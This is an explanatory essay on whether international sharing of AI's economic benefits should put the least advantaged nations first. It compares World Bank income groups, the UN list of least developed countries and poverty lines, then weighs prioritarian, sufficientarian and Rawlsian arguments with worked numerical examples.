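# Should the sharing of AI's benefits between countries put the least advantaged nations first?

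## What AI benefit-sharing is and which nations are least advantaged

International AI benefit-sharing means deliberate efforts to widen or speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social gains, beyond what markets do. Different actors call for it for different reasons. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, a UN advisory body wants sharing to support development, and Trump administration officials have promoted American AI abroad to counter rivals in emerging markets. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, surveys these calls. It leaves open whether all states should get equal shares, whether shares should be proportional to population, or whether the least developed states should get more help or get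 it sooner.

Different rules for sharing give very different results. If a fund of $19.3 billion were divided equally among the UN's 193 member states, each would receive $100 million. That is roughly $10,000 for every inhabitant of Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people, and seven cents for every inhabitant of India. Dividing the fund by population would give everyone on Earth a little over $2, and Tuvalu about $23,000 in total. A rule that favours the least developed countries would give a third result, but nobody can calculate it without first deciding which countries those are and what favouring them means.

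Under this definition, whether an actor is sharing benefits depends on what it does, whatever its motive. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions in Nairobi at its ordinary price is trading. A government that lends Kenya money on easy terms to buy the same subscriptions is sharing, even if its real aim is to keep a Chinese competitor out. In practice, trade and sharing can be hard to tell apart. Companies such as Netflix charge less in some countries because doing so is profitable, and Dennis and colleagues suspect that AI companies may already be holding prices down to win users. A discount that a company would have offered anyway adds nothing beyond what the market would have provided.

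### What could be shared, and why

Dennis and colleagues sort the options by stage of production: what goes into an AI model, the model itself, and the money it earns.

Development resources are the inputs to building AI, including data, skilled people, knowledge of how to train models, and compute. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models. Several states could, for example, set up a shared pool of compute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members jointly pay for its machines.

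Access to models covers finished applications, programming interfaces that let developers build on a company's model, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Regional pricing is a simple way to widen access. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide. Over a year, that came to at least a fifth of average income per person in low-income countries, so a lower local price would make a real difference there.

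The best-known proposal for sharing AI's financial proceeds is the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away a share of any extremely large future profits.

The form of sharing a donor chooses favours some recipients over others, even if the donor does not intend this. Money can go straight to the people most in need, whereas compute and data go first to AI developers in poorer countries and benefit other citizens only through them. Programming interfaces likewise do most for people who already have technical skills.

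The motives for sharing AI's benefits further skew how they are shared. One motive is economic growth and development. In 2023 the UK, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI programmes for development in Africa. Another is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms. India's government backs home-grown applications that run on open models, which suit this purpose because no supplier can take back weights that a developer has already downloaded. The third motive is geopolitical. Between January 2020 and September 2023 the US Export-Import Bank authorised a tiny sum, nearly $8 million, to finance other countries' purchases of American AI technology. States may also share benefits to win support for safety rules or to ease the race to build powerful AI first, which tempts companies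 and states to cut safety or move faster.

Which countries come first depends on the motive for sharing. Someone who cares about growth and poverty has reason to start with the poorest. Someone who cares about self-determination may start with countries that already have engineers and reliable electricity, since compute is of little use without them. A government with geopolitical aims starts with the states it needs, which may be quite rich. Dennis and colleagues consider a case in which the US, far ahead in AI, shares some benefits with competitor states to reassure them that their basic interests are safe. That would give China priority over a much poorer country such as Chad.

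In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object to the term itself. They argue that "sharing" may amount to dependency and that "benefits" hides the extractive roots of the profits. They expect the practice, on its current course, to strengthen the US and China rather than the recipient countries. Their opinion essay offers no data on AI programmes, but it cites a precedent from global health: countries that supply genetic material for research usually don't receive the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. A scheme can therefore be called benefit-sharing and still deliver very little to the poorer party. Rankings of countries by what they receive should also consider what they end up controlling.

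### Who counts as least advantaged

Much of the debate concerns "low- and middle-income countries", a category that is nearly useless for identifying the poorest countries. It covers every economy below the World Bank's high-income line, including China, one of the two main frontier states (countries that host developers of the most capable AI models).

The World Bank's finer income groups are a better guide to which nations are least advantaged. Every July the Bank sorts economies by gross national income per person, roughly everything a country's residents earn in a year divided by their number. The current cut-offs, listed in Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), apply to income in 2025. A country is low-income at $1,175 per person or less, lower-middle-income up to $4,635, upper-middle-income up to $14,375, and high-income above that. The classification helps decide which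 countries can get cheap loans and development assistance. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), the low-income group has shrunk from 30% of economies in 1987 to 11% now, about two dozen of the 218 on the list.

A country can move to a different income group because its statistics were revised, even if no one's life has changed. Togo left the low-income group in July 2026, and the World Bank attributes this mainly to a census that cut the estimate of Togo's population by 11.7%, which raised its estimated income per person. Togo's economy also grew by 5.9% in 2025. Jordan went up a group after its statisticians revised the national accounts and found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought. Missing data can also leave a country without a classification, as happened in 2024 to Ethiopia, one of the most populous countries in Africa. A fund that paid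 out strictly by income group would have had no rule for Ethiopia that year.

The United Nations has kept a separate list of least developed countries (LDCs) since 1971. A country leaves the list, or "graduates", based on three criteria: income per person, an index of human assets (health and education), and an index of economic and environmental vulnerability. It must meet two of the three at two consecutive reviews, which the UN holds every three years (The Diplomat, *Nepal's LDC Graduation Masks Deep Economic Fragility*, 2025). At the 2024 review, the thresholds were income of at least $1,306, a human assets score of at least 66 and a vulnerability score of 32 or lower (UN DESA, 2025). There were 45 LDCs at that review. São Tomé and Príncipe has since left, as did Laos on 24 November 2026 (WTO, 2026), leaving 43.

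Laos shows how much poverty can remain after a country leaves the least developed country (LDC) category. Xinhua's *Laos graduates from LDC status after decades of development progress* (2026) takes its figures from an article by a Lao deputy foreign minister and the UN's coordinator in the country, who have every reason to celebrate. By their account, the national poverty rate fell from 46% in 1993 to around 15% today, and deaths of children under five fell from more than 100 per 1,000 births in 2000 to around 40 in 2022. Despite this progress, about one Lao in seven is still poor by the national measure, and an AI fund open only to LDCs would now exclude all of them.

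Other countries stay on the list for political reasons. Bangladesh was due to leave on the same day as Laos. It had exceeded all three criteria in consecutive reviews, by wide margins in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Bangladesh Graduation Readiness Assessment*. But in October 2026 the General Assembly postponed its departure and Nepal's by three years, to 24 November 2029. Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026) mentions economic uncertainty and outside shocks among the reasons, and also notes that both countries stand to lose duty-free, quota-free entry to the European market. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. If LDC status also brought AI benefits, governments would have one more reason to keep it.

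A poverty line identifies poor people instead of poor countries. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 per person per day, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) associates living below this line with unmet needs as basic as food and shelter. The World Bank's *Poverty* page puts the number of people below the line at 811 million in 2026, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990, while the United Nations' *No poverty* page gives 826 million. Both figures are about one person in ten. The difference of 15 million is smaller than the 21 million people the World Bank (2026) added to its estimate for one region in March 2026, mostly because of a new survey from Pakistan.

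In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues put the number of people in extreme poverty at nearly 700 million. The rise since then isn't evidence of a surge in poverty, because in June 2025 the World Bank raised the poverty line from $2.15 to $3 a day and, as Our World in Data explains, changed its income estimates at the same time.

These measures can point in quite different directions:

- Tuvalu is upper-middle-income in the copy of the Bank's list in ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), which puts it in the same group as China and Brazil. The UN still counts it as least developed, largely because a handful of low-lying atolls is so exposed to shocks.
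- Syria is low-income by the Bank's measure but has never been on the UN's list. (In January 2025 it was also outside the countries where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered their chatbots.)
- Nigeria is lower-middle-income and is not an LDC either, though few countries have more people in extreme poverty.

An "LDCs first" rule would put Tuvalu's 10,000 people ahead of everyone in Syria and Nigeria. A "low-income countries first" rule would include Syria but leave out Tuvalu and Nigeria. Only ranking countries by their number of poor people would put Nigeria near the top. The lists differ because they measure different things. The UN's list partly measures fragility, while the World Bank's measures average income. A scheme that uses either one to identify the poorest people will predictably misdirect benefits.

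### What it could mean to come first

Arguments for helping the worst off rely largely on two ethical views. The first is prioritarianism, the view that a gain in a person's wellbeing matters more the worse off that person is. Prioritarians multiply each gain by a priority weight, which is higher for people who are worse off, and prefer the arrangement with the largest weighted total.

Sufficientarianism is the view that the most important aim of distribution is for everyone to have enough, as set by a threshold. A sufficientarian who put the threshold at $3 a day would worry first about the 811 million people below it, and much less about gaps among people above it.

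Both views are about individual people, while benefit-sharing mostly happens between states and companies. Ranking nations is a rough substitute for ranking people, and how well it works depends on who within each country receives the help.

"Prioritize" is ambiguous too. It can refer to timing, with the poorest countries getting access or money in the first year while everyone else waits, even if all end up with the same amount. Getting benefits earlier matters a great deal if early gains lead to further gains, but it makes little difference to a country that lacks the electricity and internet connections to use them.

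Putting the least advantaged nations first can also mean giving them a larger share, whenever the help comes. Dennis and colleagues included both meanings when they asked about "more or quicker aid", but a scheme can offer one without the other. A larger share can still be small for each person. If all of the imaginary $19.3 billion went to people in extreme poverty, each would get about $24, enough to live at the poverty line for eight days.

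Putting the least advantaged nations first can also mean a veto on any arrangement that would leave the poorest worse off than they would have been without it. The veto could be a rule in a treaty or a fund's charter rather than an actual vote. It rules out losses for the poorest but doesn't promise them any gain, and how much it protects them depends on which alternative the arrangement is compared with. Dennis and colleagues describe how a frontier state could restrict trade in technology that markets would otherwise have spread, and then offer to ease the restrictions in return for concessions. The offer would leave a poor country better off than under the restrictions, but it may well leave it worse off than under open trade. A veto that used the restrictions as its baseline would still allow the deal.

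The three meanings can also conflict. Moving scarce chips from the leading developers to poor countries would give those countries a larger share of today's compute. But it might also slow progress at the frontier and delay advances, such as new medicines, that would have reached them anyway. If the delay harmed them more than the chips helped them, the veto would block a transfer that the goal of a larger share seems to require.

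## The case for putting the worst off first

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined having two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family could move to the city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child could flourish. The suburb would benefit the healthy child more than the city would benefit the disabled child, but Nagel thought that helping the disabled child was still more urgent. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit illustrated the choice with numbers. The healthy child has a wellbeing of 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child has 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb.

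Utilitarians, who want the largest total of wellbeing, choose the suburb by 34 to 30. Parfit saw two different reasons for choosing the city. Someone might think the gap between the children is bad in itself. A prioritarian, who holds what Parfit called the Priority View, would instead care about how badly off the disabled child is, whatever anyone else has. Parfit compared this view to altitude. Climbers high on a mountain struggle to breathe, and they would struggle just as much if nobody stood below them. In the same way, the disabled child's claim to help would be as strong without a healthy sibling.

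Matthew Adler of Duke University has done much to turn this idea into a tool for judging policies. Adler (2019), in *Measuring Social Welfare*, introduces the general method, which economists call a social welfare function. It describes each possible outcome as a list of numbers, one for each person's wellbeing, and then applies a rule for ranking the lists. The utilitarian rule adds the numbers up. The prioritarian rule transforms each number first and then adds:

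W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

Here u is a person's wellbeing, and g is a function that always rises with u, but ever more slowly. The best policy is the one with the highest W. The priority weight on a small gain to a person is the slope of g at that person's level of wellbeing.

Adler and Norheim (2022) point out in the *Introduction* to *Prioritarianism in Practice* that this rule lets an official ignore everyone a decision doesn't affect. An official dividing a fund between Chad and Malawi does not need to know how rich Norwegians are becoming, unless they care about equality itself, since Norwegian incomes change how unequal the world is.

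The formula's result in Nagel's case depends on the choice of g. If g is the square root, the suburb scores higher, 8.00 to 7.63. If g(u) is −1/u, the city scores slightly higher, −0.150 to −0.151. Giving some priority to the worse-off child is easy to defend, but choosing the city requires giving that child so much priority that one unit of their wellbeing outweighs five of the other child's.

### What a dollar counts for at three incomes

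A dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and utilitarians have long used this fact to argue for redistribution. Prioritarians accept it but also claim that when two people would gain the same amount of wellbeing, the gain to the worse-off person matters more. Parfit notes that the utilitarian's point is an empirical generalisation with exceptions. An advanced chip, for instance, may do less good in a town without reliable electricity than in a rich city. The prioritarian's claim is a moral one, so empirical exceptions like this don't count against it.

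Ordinary benefit–cost analysis adds up gains in money regardless of how rich the recipients are, as Adler (2016) explains in *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights*. It counts an extra dollar the same for three people with yearly incomes of $700, $3,000 and $60,000.

Suppose that wellbeing is the natural logarithm of income, u = ln(income), a common simplification on which every 10% rise in income brings the same gain. An extra dollar then adds about 1/income to a person's wellbeing. A dollar adds about 4.3 times as much wellbeing for the person on $700 as for the person on $3,000 (3,000/700), and about 86 times as much as for the person on $60,000. A utilitarian would accept this calculation, because it does not yet give extra weight to the wellbeing of the worse off.

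To give priority to the worse off, let g(u) = −exp(−u). Since u is ln(income), g(u) equals −1/income, and an extra dollar adds about 1/income² to the total. This squares the earlier ratios. A dollar to the person on $700 now counts about 18 times as much as one to the person on $3,000 and about 7,300 times as much as one to the person on $60,000.

Reaching the poorest people often costs more, because of bad roads, fraud or a lack of bank accounts. Suppose a donor can give to the person on $3,000 without loss, but loses some share L of what it sends to the person on $700. Without priority, the poorest person is still the better choice as long as (1 − L) × 4.3 is greater than 1, so the break-even loss is 1 − 700/3,000, or about 77%. With priority, the break-even loss is 1 − (700/3,000)², or about 95%.

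The strength of priority is adjustable. Writing g(u) = −exp(−ku), a larger k means more priority:

| Strength of priority | A dollar at $700 compared with one at $3,000 | A dollar at $700 compared with one at $60,000 | Break-even loss against the person on $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (g(u) = u) | 4.3 times | 86 times | 77% |
| k = ½ | 8.9 times | 790 times | 89% |
| k = 1 | 18 times | 7,300 times | 95% |
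| k = 2 | 79 times | 630,000 times | 99% |

If less than 77% of the money goes missing, utilitarians and prioritarians both give to the person on $700. If more than 95% goes missing, a prioritarian with k = 1 joins the utilitarian in giving to the person on $3,000. They disagree only between those two figures. If the choice is instead between the person on $700 and the person on $60,000, even a utilitarian gives to the poorer person until almost 99% of the money goes missing. The case for sending money from rich countries to the poorest people therefore barely depends on prioritarianism. It depends much more on the assumption that wellbeing rises roughly with the logarithm of income, and on the empirical question of how much money arrives.

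Money should count as having arrived only when it reaches the poor person. If a dollar sent to a low-income country ends up with an official who earns $60,000, it counts for 1/7,300 of what the donor intended.

A single year's income can also be misleading. A medical student may live on very little this year and be rich for the next forty. Parfit asks whether priority should go to people who are worse off over their whole lives, people who are worse off at the time, or the most urgent needs. These tests probably give the same answer for most people in extreme poverty. They can give different answers for a middle-income country at war, whose people may be in desperate need now but have had better lives overall than people in a peaceful, very poor country.

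### Weighted priority and Rawls's absolute priority

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the worst off much stronger priority. His difference principle allows inequalities in a society only if they benefit its worst-off members. As a rule for ranking outcomes, it becomes maximin, which chooses the outcome whose worst-off person is best off. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off person in each outcome, and so on upward. Adler and Norheim place prioritarianism between utilitarianism, which gives the worse off no extra weight, and leximin, which gives them absolute priority.

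The difference is large when many people could each gain a little. An AI service might be worth $100 a year to each of a billion people with incomes of $60,000. The alternative is to give $100 a year to people with incomes of $700. How many of them would have to benefit for the alternative to be as good?

- With no priority, about 12.5 million.
- With priority at k = 1, about 155,000.
- Under leximin, a single person would be enough, as long as nobody is poorer.

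The prioritarian treats about $16 million for the very poor as equal to $100 billion for the rich. That priority is large but limited, so a big enough gain to the better off can justify a loss to the worst off. Porter (2012) likewise argues in *In Defence of the Priority View* that, for a prioritarian, a gain to the better off must be sufficiently larger than the loss to the worse off to justify it.

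Weighted priority doesn't support a veto on any arrangement that leaves the poorest worse off. If a trade deal left a few thousand very poor people slightly worse off but brought large gains to hundreds of millions who were slightly less poor, a prioritarian would probably accept it and then look for a way to compensate the losers. Maximin would rule the deal out if the losers were the world's worst off. But maximin can also permit great inequality. It would allow an arrangement that makes shareholders billions and gives the poorest person one cent, unless another arrangement would give that person more.

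### From persons to the world

On the Priority View, a benefit matters more if its recipient is badly off. Whether the recipient lives in the donor's country makes no difference, so Parfit thinks the view naturally covers everyone.

Many other views about fair shares apply only within a country. Parfit describes theories on which people owe equal shares only to those who helped produce the goods, or only to members of their own community. On these theories, it is irrelevant that outsiders may be far worse off. This restriction matters a great deal because the largest inequalities are between people in different parts of the world. Someone who cares strongly about equality within one country may even favour less global redistribution than a utilitarian does.

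Rawls meant his difference principle for a single society. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), the political theorist Charles Beitz argued that it should apply to the whole world, because trade and investment already tie countries into a scheme of cooperation much like the one inside a state. Under this global version, inequalities must benefit the world's worst off. AI developers in California could make large profits only under rules that did as much as possible for those people.

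Beitz's argument depends on the premise that claims to a share come from taking part in a common economy. Such claims look weakest for people who barely take part in it, such as subsistence farmers in a country with little foreign trade. These are often the people the principle is supposed to help. Prioritarians don't need this premise because they start from how badly off the farmers are, regardless of their trade links.

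An appeal to luck also extends the argument from individuals to the world, because nobody earns their birthplace. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) includes the contingencies of birth among five arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. Parfit examines this kind of reasoning through a series of cases. In the first, manna falls from the sky onto some people and not others, and few would say that the lucky ones deserve it. In the second, people work equally hard on unequal soil, and some become rich through what he calls productive luck. The remaining cases involve people with unequal talents, then people who differ in how hard they work, and finally people who simply make different choices. With each case, the claim that inequality is just bad luck becomes harder to accept.

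Being born in Norway instead of Chad is almost as much a matter of luck as receiving manna from heaven. Income from AI depends less on luck. Engineers at the leading companies work hard and have rare skills, but they also benefit from universities, capital markets and power grids that earlier generations built. Parfit says that whether their effort cancels out that luck may be the most important question in the debate, and many people think it does.

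The argument that people don't deserve the advantages of their birthplace is incomplete. Parfit distinguishes between showing that an inequality is not justified and showing that someone ought to correct it. The first establishes only that people with undeserved advantages can't object on principle to giving some of them up. It doesn't establish who should receive the resources. A utilitarian would send them wherever they did the most good, and an egalitarian would use them to make people more equal. To conclude that the worst off come first, the argument needs something like the Priority View as an extra premise.

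### Why priority and not equality

An egalitarian could favour the poorest countries too, since helping them narrows the gap with the rest. Parfit prefers priority to equality because of the levelling-down objection. Suppose a solar storm destroyed the data centres of every rich country, while poor countries, which had hardly any, neither gained nor lost. The world would be more equal. Anyone who believes inequality is bad in itself has to say that the storm made things better in one respect, even if it was terrible overall. Many people find this absurd, because the storm benefited nobody. A prioritarian would say that the storm made things worse and in no respect better.

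Parfit came to treat the levelling-down objection as strong but inconclusive. In *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), he accepts that it is not absurd to find something good in everyone's being equally badly off. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, who defend equality, find nothing wrong with this implication. They write in *Equality versus Priority* that it is unfair for some people to be worse off through no fault of their own. When levelling down removes that unfairness, they see an improvement in one respect, though the losses may outweigh it.

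Some egalitarians avoid the problem by treating equality as a duty rather than a feature of good outcomes. They can say that people who are worse off have a claim to be raised up, but no claim that others be brought down. Parfit imagines a world whose two halves have never heard of each other, one at a wellbeing of 100 and the other at 200. Many people would think it better for everyone to be at 145, despite the lower average. But an egalitarian who objects only to wrongdoing can't say so, because nobody has done anything wrong. A prioritarian can, if they give enough extra weight to benefits for the worse off.

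If inequality is bad in itself, there is some reason to hold back AI in rich countries purely to stop the gap with poor countries from growing, but on the Priority View there is none unless slower progress somehow made poor people better off.

### Risks that fall on one person

The best-known attack on prioritarianism, from Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009), concerns a choice made for one person under uncertainty. In their original case, someone has an even chance of developing a very severe impairment or a slight one, and must choose a treatment before finding out which. One treatment helps only with the severe impairment and the other only with the slight one. The patient, thinking clearly, is indifferent between the treatments, but a prioritarian stranger choosing for the patient can't be, because prioritarians give a benefit more weight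 if the patient turns out to be severely impaired.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve later restated the problem with numbers. Cathy, a young teenager, has an even chance of staying healthy or becoming disabled. Her family can move to the city, where her wellbeing will be 60 if she is healthy and 39 if she is disabled, or to the suburb, where it will be 70 or 30. Her expected wellbeing is slightly higher in the suburb, at 50 rather than 49.5. But a prioritarian who gives even modest extra weight to raising her wellbeing from 30 to 39 chooses the city.

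They think this choice is mistaken because it goes against the expected interests of Cathy, the only person it affects, and because it treats her two possible futures as if they belonged to two children with competing claims. However things turned out, a parent who chose the suburb could tell Cathy that it had been the best bet for her, but nobody could say that to a disabled child whose healthy sister got all the benefit.

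The same problem can arise in an aid programme. A farmer could have a safe income of $1,000, or try a new AI-based service that would give her an equal chance of ending up with $700 or $1,500. If wellbeing is ln(income), the gamble is slightly better for her, equivalent to a certain income of about $1,025. A donor who applies priority at k = 1 values the gamble at only about $955, and so chooses the safe option for her.

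One repair is to apply g to each person's expected wellbeing instead of their final wellbeing. This gives the answer Otsuka and Voorhoeve want in Cathy's case, but they show that it fails elsewhere. Suppose one of two children will certainly become disabled, but nobody knows which. The suburb gives each child higher expected wellbeing, so the repaired view favors it, even though it is certain to leave one child at 30 and raise the other to 70. Parfit's own proposal gives weight to both expected and final wellbeing. Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider it the most plausible version of the view, but object that it still sometimes overrides a person's interests when nobody else's fate is at stake.

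Defenders of priority have mostly accepted what their view implies about the single person. Porter doesn't find it counterintuitive to save someone from the risk of spending most of a lifetime in bed, even if she is indifferent herself. He also notes that Otsuka and Voorhoeve at first offered survey evidence only for their judgement about groups, not for their judgement about one person. Their later paper cites studies in which people generally give the worst off much more weight in trade-offs between people than in trade-offs within one life. This supports their account of what people believe, though those beliefs could be wrong.

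Parfit replies that caution is reasonable when we choose for people we can't consult. If we can ask them, and they want to take the gamble, we should usually respect that. He also argues against his critics by imagining two hells. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In the other, a billion people each suffer for one minute. The second contains slightly more suffering in total, but the first is clearly worse. Giving priority to the worse off can explain why, but inequality can't, since everyone within each hell suffers equally.

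Even with these replies, prioritarians who choose the city for Cathy are choosing something that is worse in expectation for everyone affected. *In defense of priority (and equality)* argues that they therefore can't consistently raise the levelling-down objection, the objection that egalitarians are mistaken to see value in something that benefits no one.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve's dispute with Parfit matters less for dividing AI's gains between countries than its prominence suggests. When the choice is between a poor person in Malawi and a rich one in California, they agree with Parfit in favouring the person who is worse off, but disagree with him about why. Their objection does matter when a donor picks between safe and risky projects for the same people. In that case, Parfit's advice to ask those people seems right whichever theory is correct.

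### How much priority, and at what cost

Prioritarianism doesn't specify how large the priority weight should be. Parfit admits that we have to use our judgement. Adler and Norheim present this as a strength, because a policymaker can choose whatever degree of priority seems reasonable. A sceptic could reply that this also lets the policymaker pick the degree that gives the result they want. A dollar to the person on $700 is worth 790 times a dollar to the person on $60,000 if k is ½, and 630,000 times if k is 2.

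But leaving out extra weight for the worst off is still a choice about how much to give them. Utilitarianism sets that weight at zero and leximin sets it at infinity, and both need defending. Egalitarians have to decide how much equality matters compared with wellbeing and how to compare different patterns of inequality, a problem that prioritarians don't have. An analyst can try several values of k and see whether the ranking of policies changes. A programme for the poorest that loses 40% of its budget along the way still beats the alternative in every row of the table above.

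A more serious difficulty is that this form of priority can favor small gains to the worst off at enormous cost to others. With k = 1, g(u) is −1/income, which can never rise above zero, so however much money the person on $60,000 receives, the total can go up by no more than 1/60,000. Giving $8.27 to the person on $700 raises the total by slightly more than that, so it outweighs any amount given to the richer person, even a billion dollars. For this pair, a supposedly moderate form of priority comes close to absolute priority.

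On the logarithmic scale, a billion dollars raises the wellbeing of someone who is already comfortable about 830 times as much as $8.26 raises the poor person's, so it doesn't help much to say that the billion does little for the comfortable person.

A better reply is to choose a g with no ceiling. If g is the square root of wellbeing, with zero set at an income of $1, a large enough gain to the rich person can always count for more, so the extreme result no longer follows. But this g also removes most of the priority for the poorer person, because a dollar to the person on $700 counts only 4.7 times as much as one to the person on $3,000, compared with 4.3 times for a utilitarian.

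Prioritarians can also point out that the ceiling applies to each person separately. Advances in AI usually benefit many people at once, and enough small gains can add up, as they did for the billion users of the imaginary service. The formula also gives the same high priority weight to gains that reach the poor later, such as new medicines. Putting the worst off first can therefore mean funding research in a rich country, provided the results reach the poor.

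Someone who still thinks this means giving up too much for small gains might keep a strong priority for people in severe poverty and drop it for everyone who has enough. This would avoid ranking a small gain to a comfortable person above a much larger gain to someone richer, but it requires deciding how much is enough.

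## The case for bringing everyone up to a minimum

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only forty units exist. If they share the medicine equally, each gets four units and all ten die, whereas giving five units each to eight people saves those eight. Frankfurt concluded in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that the aim should be for each person to have enough, not for everyone to have the same. If everyone had enough, he wrote, it would be "of no moral consequence" that some had more.

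This is sufficientarianism in its original form. It combines a positive claim, that it is especially important for people to reach some threshold, with a negative claim, that inequality above the threshold matters little or not at all. The political philosopher Paula Casal separated the two claims in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), and later writers have largely kept her terms.

The medicine case doesn't quite establish even the positive claim. A utilitarian would also save the eight, because four units help nobody. Knight's *Enough Is Too Much* gives the example of 100 pills that free someone from severe pain, where any further pills would only be decorative. Every credible theory of distribution gives some importance to the hundredth pill. To have a distinct theory, sufficientarians need a threshold that matters in itself, even if life improves equally smoothly above and below it.

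### Why priority might run out

*Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp, 2003) contains the best-known argument for such a threshold, the Beverly Hills case. Crisp imagines ten rich people with a wellbeing of 80 and 10,000 super-rich people with a wellbeing of 90. Someone can give fine wine to one group or the other, raising each drinker's wellbeing by two points. Crisp finds it absurd to put the rich group first, and he would see no reason to favour them even if the groups were the same size. If he is right, being worse off than someone else doesn't always strengthen a person's claim. Prioritarians can reply that, at such high levels of wellbeing, their view gives the rich only a slightly stronger claim than the super-rich, and that so small a difference is easy to mistake for no difference.

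Crisp also argues that prioritarians can fail the people they mean to help. Suppose ten people have a wellbeing of 1 and 15,000 have 98. A one-point gain counts for 100 at the bottom of the scale and steadily less further up. Relieving the pain of the ten would raise them to 51, which counts for 37,750 in total. Giving each of the others a really good chocolate, worth one point of wellbeing, counts for 3 per person, or 45,000 in total, so a prioritarian would choose the chocolates. Steeper weights would only increase the number of better-off people needed to outweigh the ten.

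Crisp's alternative starts from an impartial spectator who feels compassion for people who are badly off. Anyone below the threshold below which the spectator feels compassion gets absolute priority over anyone above it, as long as the benefit isn't trivial. Among those below it, a benefit matters more if it is larger, reaches more people or goes to people who are worse off. Above the threshold nobody has priority, though Crisp thinks maximising total wellbeing is plausible there.

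Giving absolute priority to people below a threshold can mean forgoing much larger benefits to others. If the threshold is 25, Crisp's principle puts raising one person from 22 to 24 ahead of raising a whole group from 26 to 100. Crisp accepts this because he thinks there is a special reason to help the person at 22. Knight thinks this goes too far, because rare diseases and accidents will always leave someone below the line, and a society that gave those people absolute priority might never have anything left for anyone else.

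Knight suggests that sufficientarians could treat reaching the threshold as very important but let other goals sometimes outweigh it. Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, similarly describes the basic idea as giving "at least some priority" to people below the threshold. This milder version is much easier to accept. But its supporters have to defend a threshold as well as a weight, whereas prioritarians only have to defend weights.

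### Inequality among people who have enough

Suppose everyone on Earth has at least $5,000 a year, that this is enough, and that an AI company has $8 trillion to give away. It could give $1,000 to each of eight billion people, or $8 billion to each of its thousand largest shareholders. On Frankfurt's view, fairness gives no reason to prefer the first option. Someone who followed Crisp and maximised wellbeing above the threshold would choose the first option, but only because an extra $1,000 does more for someone on $5,000 than for a billionaire.

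Casal objects mainly to this indifference. According to Knight, she argues that once everyone has enough, Frankfurt's doctrine overlooks some people being much better off merely because of the families they were born into, or because of racial or religious discrimination. According to Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, a report on a reading group's discussion of her article, Casal concluded that thresholds can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them.

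Sufficientarians can't simply drop the negative claim, because it may be what makes their view distinctive. In *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen treat it as the distinctive claim, pointing out that many non-sufficientarians also accept that lifting people above some threshold is especially important.

In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, Shields (2012) proposes a middle position, on which there are weighty reasons to make sure that people have enough, and once they do, the reasons for benefiting them further change in kind. For example, hunger is a reason to give someone money, but if nobody is hungry, the reason for dividing a surplus one way or another might be equality or what each person contributed. Vandamme notes in *Why not More Equality?* that this position doesn't deny that inequalities above the threshold can be unjust. Shields (2017), replying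 to critics, explicitly rejects the negative claim that they can't be.

Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, objects that Shields says too little about how to weigh the different kinds of reason against each other, and doesn't show why anyone needs a shift at all. The complaint about weighing matters in practice. If a fund could either feed people in Malawi or correct an unfair division between Poland and Germany, its managers would need to know how much unfairness to tolerate for each person they feed.

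A narrower definition may be enough for deciding who comes first. In *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, Timmer (2021) argues that sufficientarians only have to hold that benefits below the threshold have priority over benefits of the same kind above it, for reasons that don't depend on some further goal. They can disagree about whether the surplus should be shared equally, go to the worst off, or go wherever it does the most good.

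### A minimum for countries

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argued for a duty of assistance rather than accept Beitz's proposal to apply the difference principle to the whole world. On his account, peoples with just or decent institutions owe help to "burdened societies", which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to sustain such institutions. A decent society in Rawls's sense need not be a democracy, but it must consult its people and respect basic human rights, including the right to subsistence. The duty ends once a society can sustain just or decent institutions, even if it is still poor compared with others.

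Rawls defended ending aid once a country reaches the minimum with a story about two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be unacceptable to tax the first country for the benefit of the second, since each made its own choice, but a global difference principle would require the tax to continue.

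This story fits AI only in part. A country whose voters rejected data centres because of the noise would resemble Rawls's leisurely society, but Chad never had that choice. Rawls would probably answer that a country's fortunes depend more on its political culture than on its resources. He believed almost any society could become well-ordered if well governed. The philosopher Thomas Pogge objected that this overlooks how international rules on trade, lending and the sale of resources help keep countries poor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also count such rules among the causes of global inequality. If a few governments come to decide who may buy the best chips and models, the resulting gaps will be hard to blame on the domestic choices of the countries that go without.

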